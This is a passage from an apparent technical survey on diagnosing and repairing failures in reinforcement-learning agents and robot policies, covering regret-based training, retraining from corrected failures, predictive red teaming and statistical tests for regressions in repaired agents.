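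Unlike Pan and colleagues' frozen adversary, FGSM and PGD recalculate the disturbance from whichever network they are attacking, so they adapt when the policy changes. But the test attacks had the same strength as those in training and altered the same readings, so a controller that passes may still fail under larger errors or a broken inverter.

### Choose environments by regret

An adversary that controls the environment can win by making the task impossible, just as a fuzzer can. Selecting the training cases with the lowest returns has the same flaw, because the impossible cases come first. *Regret* avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy for the same environment:

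$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - U(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the environment, $U$ is the expected return, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that environment. Suppose the robot scores 0 at a wall too high to climb, 20 on a steep hill and 98 on flat ground, and the best possible scores are 0, 100 and 100. Its regret is 0 at the wall, 80 on the hill and 2 on flat ground. Training therefore concentrates on the hill and skips the wall, where no policy could score higher.

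Regret also discourages excessive caution. A robot that never moves may do as well as any other in the worst environment, but it misses an easy 100 points on flat ground, so its regret there is large.

In a training game based on regret, one program proposes environments that maximise the agent's regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. The main theoretical result, given in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), is that the agent can solve every solvable environment if the rewards meet certain conditions and the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only the environments that the proposing program can create.

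In practice, the best possible return is usually unknown. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes. One uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that environment so far. The other averages the amounts by which an episode went better than the agent's own estimates. Both can miss the worst weaknesses. For example, if the agent has failed a solvable hill every time, its best return so far is as low as its usual one, so the first substitute can't distinguish the hill from the wall.

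*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses *learnability*, which favours environments that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. Chen and Xie apply the same idea when they favour saved states with uncertain outcomes. Learnability can be measured without knowing the best policy, but it neglects cases that the agent always fails.

A second policy can help with those. If another robot scores 90 on the hill and the tested one scores 20, the regret is at least 70, whatever the best possible score is. Kang and colleagues' check for solvable crashes could serve this purpose. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used a similar comparison to look for weaknesses in TiZero, which plays simulated football. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas by ball position and kept the situations where TiZero's estimated regret relative to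 a reference policy was highest.

The same thesis applies regret to training in two-player games with a method called MAESTRO, which keeps a set of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the agent had high regret. It chooses the opponent and environment together, because the opponent and the environment that each cause the most trouble on average may not make the most useful pair. This kind of training suits tasks where a program can generate many environments, some of which may be impossible. Estimating regret takes extra episodes, and high regret does not mean that a situation is likely or dangerous in real use, so a developer may still want to weight the cases by how much they matter.

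### Change the training settings

These methods all change what the agent practises, but Li and colleagues found that the training program's settings (*hyperparameters*) can have a large effect on their own. Choosing the best settings for each of their 18 tasks raised robustness by an average of 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. Performance without disturbances also rose, by 52.60%.

They started from a standard configuration and changed one of 15 hyperparameters at a time. Three changes helped fairly consistently. The first was letting the *critic*, the network that estimates future reward during training, learn faster than the policy. The second was using Leaky ReLU, a function inside the network that passes on a weak signal where the usual function, ReLU, outputs zero. The third was early stopping, which here meant keeping the saved version with the best combined score. The last version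 is not always the best, because robustness and resilience can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off.

Some popular choices did harm on average, including having all the agents in a team share one network. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing keeps agents from learning specialised roles and makes the common policy more vulnerable when a disturbance affects some of the team. In later analysis, though, sharing helped when the agents were alike.

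The improvement may be smaller than reported, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using the same kinds of scores that they then reported. Such a gain can shrink on new cases, as with the grid controller's choice of lines. Chen and Xie saw this after briefly training their Ironclad agent further. The new version won 41 of 256 development games and the old version won 26, so they selected the new one. On 1,024 new games, however, the new version won 121 and the old version won 128.

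Li and colleagues have some evidence that their settings are useful more widely. When they applied the settings to ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness, its robustness rose by 65.83% and its resilience by 82.96%. They tested this different training method without adding new tasks.

Changing hyperparameters requires no failure records, so it suits an agent whose failures have many causes. However, the search takes a lot of computing. The whole study used about 230,000 GPU hours, and a change such as a new activation function normally means retraining the agent from the start. The new policy may then differ from the old one everywhere, including in situations that the old one handled well. Hyperparameters should also be tuned before any other repair is judged, because if a developer changes them and the training cases together, an improvement could come from either.

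## Repair robot policies from diagnosed failures

A developer can tune a training program's settings without knowing why an agent fails. The reason is often easier to find with robots, because a recording may show that the robot dropped a cup or searched the wrong room. The developer can then change the software around the policy, or retrain the policy on new examples of correct behaviour.

### What a success rate leaves out

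*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, published in August 2026, compares ten ways of building a household robot around a language model. The robots fetched, carried and rearranged objects in a simulated home. Across 400 tasks, the researchers altered the scene and the wording of the instructions at several levels of severity, and measured other outcomes besides success.

*Recovery cost* is the extra work a robot does between leaving its normal course and returning to acceptable progress:

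$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\,g_t$$

The trouble begins at step $t_d$ and ends at step $t_r$. The ratio $\tau_t/\tau^*_t$ compares the time a step took with its normal time, and $g_t$ measures how far planning, movement and risk exceeded their normal levels for that stage of the task. $W$ is the work that normally remains at the point where the trouble began. If $W = 10$ and the robot spends five steps of normal length with $g_t = 4$, the result is $(5 \times 4)/10 = 2$. If $W = 5$, the same five steps give 4.

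*Stability* is how little a small change disrupts an episode. The researchers measure its opposite, so lower values are better:

$$\beta = \max_{z,\,\rho}\frac{|\ell(\rho(z)) - \ell(z)|}{\lVert\rho\rVert}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is a score for how erratically the robot progresses in episode $z$, $\rho(z)$ is the same episode after a change such as a reworded instruction, and $\lVert\rho\rVert$ is the size of that change.

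*Stress capacity* is the highest stress level, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the robot still meets minimum standards for progress, recovery cost, stability and safety:

$$\lambda^* = \max\{\lambda : M(\lambda) \ge 0\}$$

$M(\lambda)$ is the margin by which the robot meets the standards at level $\lambda$. A robot that fails at 0.5 but passes at 0.8 gets a capacity of 0.8, so a tester should also check the margins at lower levels.

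Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed about the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high, at 57.3 against 11.9. CoPAL also had the higher stress capacity, 0.85 against 0.66, and the two were about equally stable. A developer working on Reflexion would therefore look first at what the robot does after something goes wrong.

However, a low recovery cost can be misleading. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, but completed only 38.5% of tasks. As with the grid agent's recovery times, the average may leave out setbacks that the robot never overcame.

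### Repairs that leave the policy unchanged

The researchers then made one repair for each measure. To reduce recovery cost, they added a program that detects faults, such as a missing object or a tool that keeps failing, and adds a hint to the language model's next prompt. To improve stability, they gave the model a running record of finished and unfinished subtasks. To reduce stress, they added a monitor that detects when the robot is waiting or repeating itself and prompts the model to do something productive or stop.

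| Target of the repair | Recovery cost | Instability from step to step | Completion under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 59.11 → 33.73 | 0.288 → 0.208 | 88.7% → 81.9% |
| Stability | 51.01 → 43.01 | 0.319 → 0.255 | 90.3% → 75.0% |
| High stress | 36.70 → 99.59 | 1.459 → 0.722 | 83.3% → 91.7% |

Each repair had a side effect. The recovery repair cut recovery cost by 43% but lowered completion under stress by about 7 percentage points. The stability repair reduced instability from step to step but barely changed the main measure $\beta$, which went from 0.679 to 0.677, and it lowered completion by 15 points. The high-stress repair raised completion but nearly tripled recovery cost, perhaps because robots that used to stand still now kept working on the problem.

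These results probably come from very few episodes. In the first two experiments, the average recovery length was 3.13, 2.38, 2.63 or 3.00. All four are multiples of one-eighth, rounded to two decimal places, as they would be if each average covered eight episodes.

All three repairs change the control loop around the language model but not its weights. They take little effort to make and are easy to undo, but the robot needs the extra programs every time it runs. Retraining is meant to build the correction into the policy itself.

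### From a failed run to a training example

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so correcting a failure requires examples of what the robot should have done. Several groups use a program to find a correct way to continue from the failure, then train the model on that example.

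*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) repairs a robot policy in repeated rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy attempts each task 50 or 200 times in simulation, depending on the task set. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then examines a sample of the failures and groups those in which the robot stalls at the same subtask in the same way. For example, one group might contain failures in which a two-armed robot is holding an object in each hand and can't pick up the next one.

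For each failure mode, the language model writes a detector, a program that searches the recorded positions of the robot and objects in every failed run. The detector marks the moment the failure first appears and an earlier moment when the robot could still have avoided it.

The language model also writes one recovery program per failure mode. The simulator restores the marked moments, and the program must complete the subtask that the policy failed. The language model revises the program using some of these moments, and the system accepts the program only if it succeeds on at least 70% of the others.

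The system then creates more examples by shifting the robot and the objects in ways that preserve the failure, running the recovery program from each altered scene, and keeping only the successful recoveries. Next, it trains the policy on the original demonstrations and all the corrections collected so far, drawing equally from the two to limit forgetting. The retrained policy runs without the language model, and the system uses its failures in the next round.

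The first round reduced the targeted failures from 29% to 16% of test episodes on RoboTwin, a set of 50 two-armed tabletop tasks. When these failures did occur, the policy recovered on its own 54% of the time, up from 18%.

The first detection programs assigned at least 94% of the original policy's failures to the correct failure mode, but only 54% to 72% of the retrained policy's failures. After the language model revised them, they assigned at least 93% of the retrained policy's failures correctly.

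### A successful correction can be a bad example

A correction that completes the task may still be harmful as training data. Qi and colleagues compared several kinds of data on one task, picking up trash, and scored it by the share of goals met at the end of an episode.

| Data added in retraining | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.63 |
| Successful demonstrations not aimed at failures | 0.64 |
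| A separate repair for each failure | 0.27 |
| One shared recovery program per failure mode | 0.76 |
| Shared programs, with altered scenes | 0.84 |

Repairs written separately made the policy much worse. Qi and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency. A robot with a movable base, a jointed trunk and a seven-jointed arm can reach the same point in many ways, and the repairs used different ones, so the policy had no clear pattern to imitate. Each score comes from only 40 test episodes, but the drop to 0.27 is too large to dismiss.

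Teng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem in *Agentic-Teacher*. Their language model also groups failures and writes repair programs, each starting at or before the mistake. But a policy trained on the programs' raw movements failed every test. The movements were so smooth and repetitive that the policy probably never learned to correct small deviations.

Adding random disturbances to the arm during the repair programs raised success to 81%. Removing frames in which nothing moved raised it to 89%, and dropping the corrections that the original policy predicted least accurately raised it to 95%.

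A correction also has to suit the policy that will use it. *AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a drone to fly to a target described in words. Its simulator returns to a saved moment before a failure, tries a different action, and lets the current policy continue from there. The candidate actions come from the policy's own alternatives and from simple rules, such as climbing over an obstacle. The system accepts an action only if the policy gets past the original point of failure in two separate flights.

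This check made the biggest difference for actions proposed by rules. Training on a standard obstacle-avoidance rule without the check lowered the drone's success rate from 46.4% to 39.8%. Training on unchecked suggestions from a mix of rules gave a success rate of 49.2%, compared with 61.6% for suggestions that the policy had completed. A sharp turn may be right for an expert pilot but leave a weaker policy in a position it can't handle.

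A policy trained only on corrections may also start using them where nothing is wrong. To limit this, Wu and colleagues add states from successful flights that need no repair and use the current policy's action as the target. Without these states, the retrained drone turned in 19.6% of its actions instead of 15.8%, and collisions rose from 29.5% to 32.0% of flights. The success rate was about 57.5% either way, so the benefit was modest.

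### Gains by round and in new places

The table shows success rates before retraining and after each round. The BEHAVIOR-1K tasks are long household chores, and the RoboCasa tasks take place in simulated kitchens.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, RoboTwin | 79% | 90% | 93% | |
| Qi and colleagues, RoboCasa | 79% | 88% | 91% | |
| Qi and colleagues, BEHAVIOR-1K | 23% | 29% | 34% | |
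| Wu and colleagues, all routes | 46.4% | 57.6% | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, familiar maps | 48.4% | 62.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, new target objects | 56.4% | 67.9% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, new maps | 36.9% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 46.2% |

On BEHAVIOR-1K, the share of goals met also rose, from 0.40 to 0.49 and then 0.56. The gains shrank from round to round. Two test runs of the same drone policy can differ by about two points, so the third round may have added nothing.

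The second round was worthwhile for the drone because the first had changed where it failed. An episode ends at the first crash, so a policy that learns to pass one obstacle then meets the next for the first time. On training routes where both the original policy and the first retrained policy failed, their failures were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when the same policy flew twice. Collecting twice as many failures from the original policy and training once gave 63.0%, compared with 66.0% from two rounds.

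But the later rounds helped little on new maps. After the first round, success rose by another 12.7 points on familiar maps but only 2.8 points on new ones. Over all three rounds, success on new maps rose by 9.4 points, about a third of the gain on familiar maps. The drone improved much more with new target objects, gaining almost 26 points.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the drone had simply learned to fly above everything, since many corrections climb over obstacles and the drone's typical peak altitude rose from 10 to 36 metres. When they capped the altitude at 15 metres above the starting point, the retrained policy kept 13.2 of its 16.2 points of improvement.

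Qi et al. and Teng et al. tested their robots on new starting arrangements of tasks used in retraining, so their gains don't show whether the robots would improve on new tasks. Teng et al. raised the success rate on LIBERO-10, a set of ten tabletop tasks, from 79.4% to 87.8%, compared with 81.4% when retraining only on the policy's own successes. On MetaWorld-10, the success rate rose from 80.4% to 90.6%, compared with 85.2% using successes alone. On three RoboCasa tasks, where the original policy had no successes to learn from, the success rate rose from 0% to 30%.

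The LIBERO-10 gain was very uneven. Teng and colleagues break down the failures for three of the ten tasks. If each failed trial appears once in their figures, the failure rate fell by 66 points on a task with two moka pots, 12 points on one with cream cheese and butter, and 6 points on one with soup. These drops total 84 points, which accounts for the entire average gain of 8.4 points across ten tasks. The other seven tasks together had no net gain, either because little changed or because gains and losses cancelled out.

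### Why labelling failures is not enough

Writing and checking corrections takes a lot of work. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the simpler approach of training on the failures themselves, labelled as failures. Their tasks contain hidden traps, such as a transparent lid over a box or a lock that opens only counterclockwise. They fine-tuned two robot policies on recordings of language-model agents attempting these tasks, using both the successes and the failures. Each instruction included the label "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure". In the test, the label was always "Outcome: success", in the hope that the policy had learned to distinguish good behaviour from bad.

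The test consisted of 31 held-out cases, each a new version of a training task, with up to three attempts per case.

| Policy and training length | Cases solved, successes only | Cases solved, successes and labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 steps | 5 | 3 |
| π0.5, 50,000 steps | 7 | 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 |

Results on the training versions also fell in all three comparisons. A drop from 7 to 2 could be chance on its own, but three drops make that less likely. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is unclear. They kept the amount of training fixed, so adding failures meant less training on successes. A longer run with the same exposure to successes would show whether the failures themselves lowered the results.

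Labelled failures probably teach a policy less than corrective demonstrations do. The drone can choose from nearly a million actions, so ruling out one gives it almost no information about which to take. The label also covers the whole run, even though most of the actions may have been fine. Xie and colleagues' recordings came from other agents, so they may not include the positions where these policies get stuck. A corrective demonstration provides an action that works in a situation the policy actually reached.

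Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, tested more directly whether learning from a better alternative helps. Their robot briefly updates its policy between attempts at the same task. A program finds the moves after which the estimated value of the situation fell most, then looks for alternatives with higher estimated value. In six simulated settings, retrying with small random variations and no update succeeded 72.0% of the time. Training the policy only to avoid the failed moves clearly reduced success, to 61.3%. Training only on the alternatives gave 72.9% and using both gave 74.9%, which are small gains over retrying without an update.

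Corrections depend on the language model diagnosing the failure correctly. In Xie and colleagues' tests of language-model agents that control a robot themselves, telling Claude Opus 5.5 the hidden cause of a failure raised its recovery rate from 43% to 93%. When it and GPT-6 Astra missed the cause, they often attributed the failure to a slip and only adjusted speed, force or distance. Qi and colleagues use detectors that read exact positions from the simulator, which makes diagnosis much easier than it would be from camera images.

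### Repairs on real robots

A physical robot can't be returned to a saved point in a task, so *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects it mid-task. The robot first learns short skills separately, such as opening a drawer or grasping an object. While the main policy works on the whole task, a detector checks for signs of an approaching failure. When it finds them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reads images and text, chooses a skill to take over. The main policy resumes once Gemini judges the problem solved. Rui and colleagues then train the main policy on the accepted repairs, but not on the mistakes that came before them.

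In one task, the robot had to open a drawer, put a roll of tape inside and close it. The original policy failed all 20 tests. It succeeded in 7 after one update and in 12 at its best. Adding human demonstrations of the same total length led to at most 10 successes, too small a difference to show which method is better. The advantage was larger on two longer tasks. The robot completed an average of 71% of a coffee-making task, compared with 46% after extra human demonstrations, and 84% of a sweeping task, compared with 63%. These figures are the best of each method's last three evaluations, from one training run per task, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

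The skills can also help with a new task. Rui and colleagues reused training on picking up cubes to prepare skills for wiping a bowl with a sponge, and repeated repairs then raised success from 45% to 100%. The new task still required new demonstrations and a separate policy, so the result shows that developers can reuse earlier teaching, but not that a policy repaired on one task will work on another.

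All these systems start from failures that have already happened. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, instead predict which conditions will cause failures, so that developers can collect demonstrations under those conditions. Their program, RoboART, takes photographs of the robot's normal workspace and uses an image generator to change the lighting, move the table or add a person. To measure how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy, it compares the network's internal response to that image with its responses to ordinary images.

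The program counts an image as abnormal if its distance from the ordinary ones exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the share of abnormal images under normal conditions matches the policy's normal failure rate. For a changed condition $f$, the predicted success rate is

$$\hat{R}_f = 1 - \alpha_f$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited images that exceed the threshold. If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold marks 35% of ordinary images as abnormal. If it marks 90% of the images with a different table height, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

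Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots, covering 12 changed conditions and two policies. The predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. An error of 19 points is too large for deciding whether a robot is safe to use, but the predictions can still help a developer choose where to collect data. For example, they correctly indicated that a change in table height would lower success far more than a person standing nearby. In the real trials, the new height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

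They then collected demonstrations in the three conditions with the worst predictions and retrained a policy on these and its original data. Success rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in those conditions, and to between two and five times in conditions without new data, which is evidence that the repair generalized beyond those three conditions. Large multiples are easier to achieve from a low starting point, though, since going from 10% to 20% is a doubling. The multiples also don't separate the benefit of choosing the worst conditions from that of having more data.

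The predictions use only images from the start of an episode, so they can't reveal a problem that isn't visible then, such as an unusually heavy cup or a slippery table.

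## Test the repaired agent on failures it was not trained on

A robot that handles new arrangements of the tasks it was retrained on may still fail in situations for which its developer collected no data. Four tests, in rough order of difficulty, help establish how far a repair generalizes.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the failures used in retraining | The agent now copes with those cases | A fix that works only in those cases |
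| Search again with the same fuzzer | The agent copes with many similar cases | Failures that this fuzzer rarely reaches |
| Search with other fuzzers | The repair extends to failures found in other ways | Failures that none of the fuzzers reach |
| Run ordinary cases set aside beforehand | The agent has kept its old skills | Rare failures, unless there are very many cases |

Ordinary cases are individually the easiest, but an agent can do worse on them even if it passes the other tests. A new adversary is a harder test than any of these four.

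### When the known failures disappear

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) repaired agents that play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels. Their program finds a route through a level and records the dangerous spots along it. Each test case checks whether the agent gets past one of these spots. When the agent fails, the program collects successful runs past the same spot and retrains the agent on a mix of these runs and the agent's own experience.

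On level 3, the first round of retraining cut the share of failed test cases to almost zero, but the agent's reward was low. It kept failing at a point that none of the 31 test cases covered. On level 4, the first round mostly fixed the cases that the original agent had failed, but the agent then failed elsewhere and became less safe overall. After a second round, only one test case still failed, in three of five runs.

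Tappler and colleagues also gave the original agent 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training. This did not make it safer on either level, so the eventual improvement probably came from the repair data, not extra practice. Replays of recorded failures need a similar comparison, because Xu and colleagues found that some are out of date. A developer should rerun the failures on the original agent too, or the repair will get credit for cases that agent could already handle.

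*MDPFuzz* (2021), which introduced the fuzzer of that name, describes running it again after retraining a set of neural networks that steer an aircraft away from collisions. The retraining data contained 13,600 steps from crashes and as many from random flights. The researchers labelled the crash steps by hand with actions that would have avoided the collision. After retraining, a 12-hour search found 29 crashes, down from 139. The average reward on 3,000 ordinary cases hardly changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

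This is a 79% drop, perhaps because the networks learned the right action and not just that a wrong one had led to a crash. But the researchers used no other fuzzer, and an average can stay steady when some cases get worse and others get better.

### Six repairs and six searches

Kang and colleagues tested repairs more thoroughly. They chose the two-legged BipedalWalker robot because Mountain Car is simple enough for an agent to overfit and because retraining the CARLA driver would have taken more than a month.

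They made six repaired versions of the robot, one from each fuzzer's crashes and one from random testing's. For all six, they used the replay method described earlier, with 10,000 crash transitions making up 52.6% of the samples and a very low learning rate of $10^{-7}$. They then ran each of the six search methods for 12 hours on each version to look for crashes, using the same start cases and settings as before.

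The table shows how the number of crashes changed. A minus sign means fewer crashes, and bold marks searches that used the same method that had supplied the training crashes.

| Source of the training crashes | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot (number of crashes) | 4,399 | 8,952 | 804 | 773 | 85 | 2,418 |
| Random testing | **−8.1%** | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
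| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | **−19.5%** | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | **0.0%** | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | **−14.1%** | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | **−11.8%** | −79.5% |
| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | **−41.5%** |

When the method that had found the training crashes searched again, it found between 0% and 41.5% fewer crashes. In 12 of the 30 combinations where a different method searched, the repaired robot did worse than the original. The largest increase followed retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, after which random testing found 6,502 crashes, up from 4,399.

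Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes led to an improvement in every column of the table. The paper's text gives these gains as 17.5% to 79.5%, but the table includes some as small as 2.0%.

### How much the crash counts can show

Five of the 12 setbacks are in the SeqDivFuzz column, where the counts are very small. SeqDivFuzz found 85 crashes in the original robot and between 98 and 105 in these five versions. But in the same paper's main comparison of fuzzers, SeqDivFuzz found an average of 97 crashes in the original robot. Relative to that average, the five increases are only 1% to 8%.

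The other starting counts also differ between the two parts of the paper. In the original robot, random testing found 8,026 crashes in the main comparison and 4,399 here, while QDFuzz found 7,330 in the main comparison and 2,418 here. Kang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The later searches may have run fewer tests in their 12 hours, for example because the computers were busier. A tester can avoid this problem by giving every search the same number of tests instead of the same amount of time.

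The CureFuzz column is of little use to a developer. Its counts stay between 785 and 804 whatever the training data, probably because CureFuzz drops a start case after one crash. The total would then depend on how many of the 1,000 start cases CureFuzz can turn into a crash, not on how often the robot falls.

The setbacks under random testing and MDPFuzz are harder to dismiss. Retraining on crashes from CureFuzz, G-Model or QDFuzz made the robot 15% to 48% worse under both tests, while repeated random searches in the main comparison varied by only about 1%. However, retraining results also depend on chance, and Kang and colleagues give one figure per combination, with no measure of spread. A robot retrained on the same CureFuzz crashes with a different random seed might not get worse by as much.

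Kang and colleagues interpret the 47.8% rise as overfitting to CureFuzz, the fuzzer that supplied the crashes. Overfitting should make the robot do especially well against CureFuzz, but CureFuzz found 804 crashes both before and after retraining. SeqDivFuzz was the only method in the table whose own crashes were the best training data against it. Some of the repaired robots may instead have lost skill in general. None of the six versions was retrained on ordinary transitions alone, a control that would have shown how much harm the updates do by themselves.

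Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes QDFuzz found by 41.5%, the largest improvement when the same fuzzer supplied the training crashes and tested the repaired agent. Kang and colleagues credit the diversity of QDFuzz's crashes. The 41.5% is weak evidence that those crashes are good training data, because QDFuzz's count seems easy to lower: crashes from four other sources reduced it by more, between 51.2% and 79.5%. A developer who relied on the 41.5% would have accepted a robot that did worse under both random testing and MDPFuzz.

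Kang and colleagues suggest that SeqDivFuzz's crashes may have helped more widely because the fuzzer discards redundant cases. In the main comparison, its crashes came from about eight groups of terrain, compared with two for every other method, although the falls themselves formed only two groups.

Another possible reason is that SeqDivFuzz found so few crashes. Getting 10,000 transitions from 85 crashes takes an average of about 118 steps from each, so the robot learns from long stretches of the same falls. If the program draws evenly from MDPFuzz's 8,952 crashes, it gets about one step from each. Connected steps may make it easier to trace a fall back to an earlier mistake. Retraining on long stretches of 85 MDPFuzz crashes would help separate the two explanations.

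All these results come from one simulated robot and one retraining method. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) offers some further evidence from simulated driving. It tested driving agents on dangerous traffic scenes created by several programs, called generators. Agents tended to do best on scenes from the generator they had trained with. For example, the agent trained with the CAT generator had its lowest collision rate on CAT scenes. An agent trained with SAGE, the paper's own generator, completed more of its route than the others in every set of dangerous scenes. SAGE exposes the agent to a wide range of danger levels during training, which may explain why the agent also did well on scenes from other generators.

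*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses the same kind of cross-test and also tests the agent on 500 traffic scenes held out from the 400 used in training. These tests check whether the agent has overfitted to one generator or to the particular roads and traffic in its training scenes.

### Count the new failures

On the 1,000 random terrains that Kang and colleagues had set aside, the original robot fell 16 times. To see whether the repaired robots fell on the same terrains, they counted regressions. A common measure is the *negative flip rate*, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines for image classifiers as the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. For an agent, it is

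$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{the original passes case } i \text{ and the repaired agent fails it}]$$

The table gives approximate counts for all six versions, calculated from the percentages Kang and colleagues report. The version retrained on MDPFuzz's crashes had a failure rate of 1.3% and a regression rate of 0.9%, or about 13 failures, 9 of them new. The other 4 were among the original 16, so retraining fixed about 12 of those.

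| Source of the training crashes | Failures fixed | New failures | Failures after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| G-Model | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| QDFuzz | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes was the only version that improved against every fuzzer. On ordinary terrain, retraining fixed 14 of its old failures but introduced 14 new ones. Its failure rate there was 1.6% both before and after, so someone who looked only at the rate might conclude that retraining had changed nothing.

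Retraining may not have caused all of these changes. If the same robot can succeed on a terrain in one run and fail on it in another, two runs of the original robot would also appear to show fixes and regressions. Running the original robot twice on the 1,000 terrains would show how many of each to expect by chance.

Even if every run is repeatable, a drop from 16 failures to 13 could be luck in the choice of terrains. The McNemar test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) examine in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, suits this comparison because both robots face the same cases. It ignores the cases that both pass or both fail and looks only at those where the result changed. Here there are 21, of which 12 were fixes and 9 were new failures. If retraining made no difference overall, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a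 split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{21}{k}\frac{1}{2^{21}} \approx 0.66$$

So chance alone would produce a difference this large about two times in three. Kang and colleagues did not run this test, so the calculation applies the standard formula to counts worked out from their percentages. Fagerland and colleagues find the exact test too cautious and recommend alternatives such as the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.52 here. The largest change in the table, from 16 failures to 26, gives 0.10 with the exact test and 0.07 with the mid-p version. None of the six changes is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

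The repairs could still have done harm, because 1,000 terrains are too few to detect small changes. Suppose that, on average, retraining fixes 12 cases in every 1,000 and breaks 9. A tester would need about 18,000 terrains to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is practical for this robot, because random testing ran about 445,000 tests in 12 hours in the main comparison. At that rate, 18,000 tests would take about half an hour per version.

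A larger set would also help resolve a conflict in the results. After the agent was retrained on crashes from random testing, random testing found 8.1% fewer crashes, but held-out failures rose from 16 to 26. Both tests use random terrain, so they should roughly agree. Chance and differences in how many tests each search ran may each explain part of the gap.

### Set the rule before retraining

A fair test of a repaired model uses data that was kept out of the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You et al., 2025) compared 16 ways of repairing image classifiers. The study used separate data for making the repair, choosing the best repaired version and running the final test, because some earlier studies had used part of the test data for the repair. It also ran each method three times. No method produced the best repair while also improving accuracy and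 preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct answers.

An agent developer can divide test cases in the same way before the first search. The final set should stay fixed, and the developer should not use it to choose between repaired versions, because repeated choices can fit the agent to that set even if it never trains on it.

Ordinary cases are an inefficient way to compare two good versions of an agent, because both pass nearly all of them. A fixed set of difficult cases helps, if it wasn't built around one agent's weaknesses. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) uses several policies to choose cases that are solvable, varied and generally difficult. Such a set can supplement the ordinary cases but can't replace them, because it doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs.

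The comparison should be paired. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it did not involve a repair. It compared a slow and a fast way of computing actions with the same robot policy. Both versions started from the same conditions with the same random seeds, and in the tests on a real robot the experimenter didn't know which version was running.

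Their results also show why a developer should check each task separately. A policy called FLOWER succeeded in 59.8% of real trials with the slow method and 63.2% with the fast one, which is not a significant difference. But with the fast method, success at opening a drawer rose from 81% to 97%, while success at closing an oven fell from 92% to 75%. Both changes remained significant after a correction for testing several tasks. An overall success rate could hide a regression in a repaired agent in the same way.

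Two versions can differ in performance even when a test finds no significant difference, so Sujit and colleagues set a margin of 3 percentage points. They called two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference was within that margin, and different only if the whole interval was outside it. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 showed equivalence, 6 showed a difference and 7 were inconclusive.

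The margin has to suit the agent. A change of 3 points is fairly small for a robot arm that succeeds 75% of the time. But the walking robot fails on only 1.6% of ordinary terrains, so its failure rate could almost triple within the same margin.

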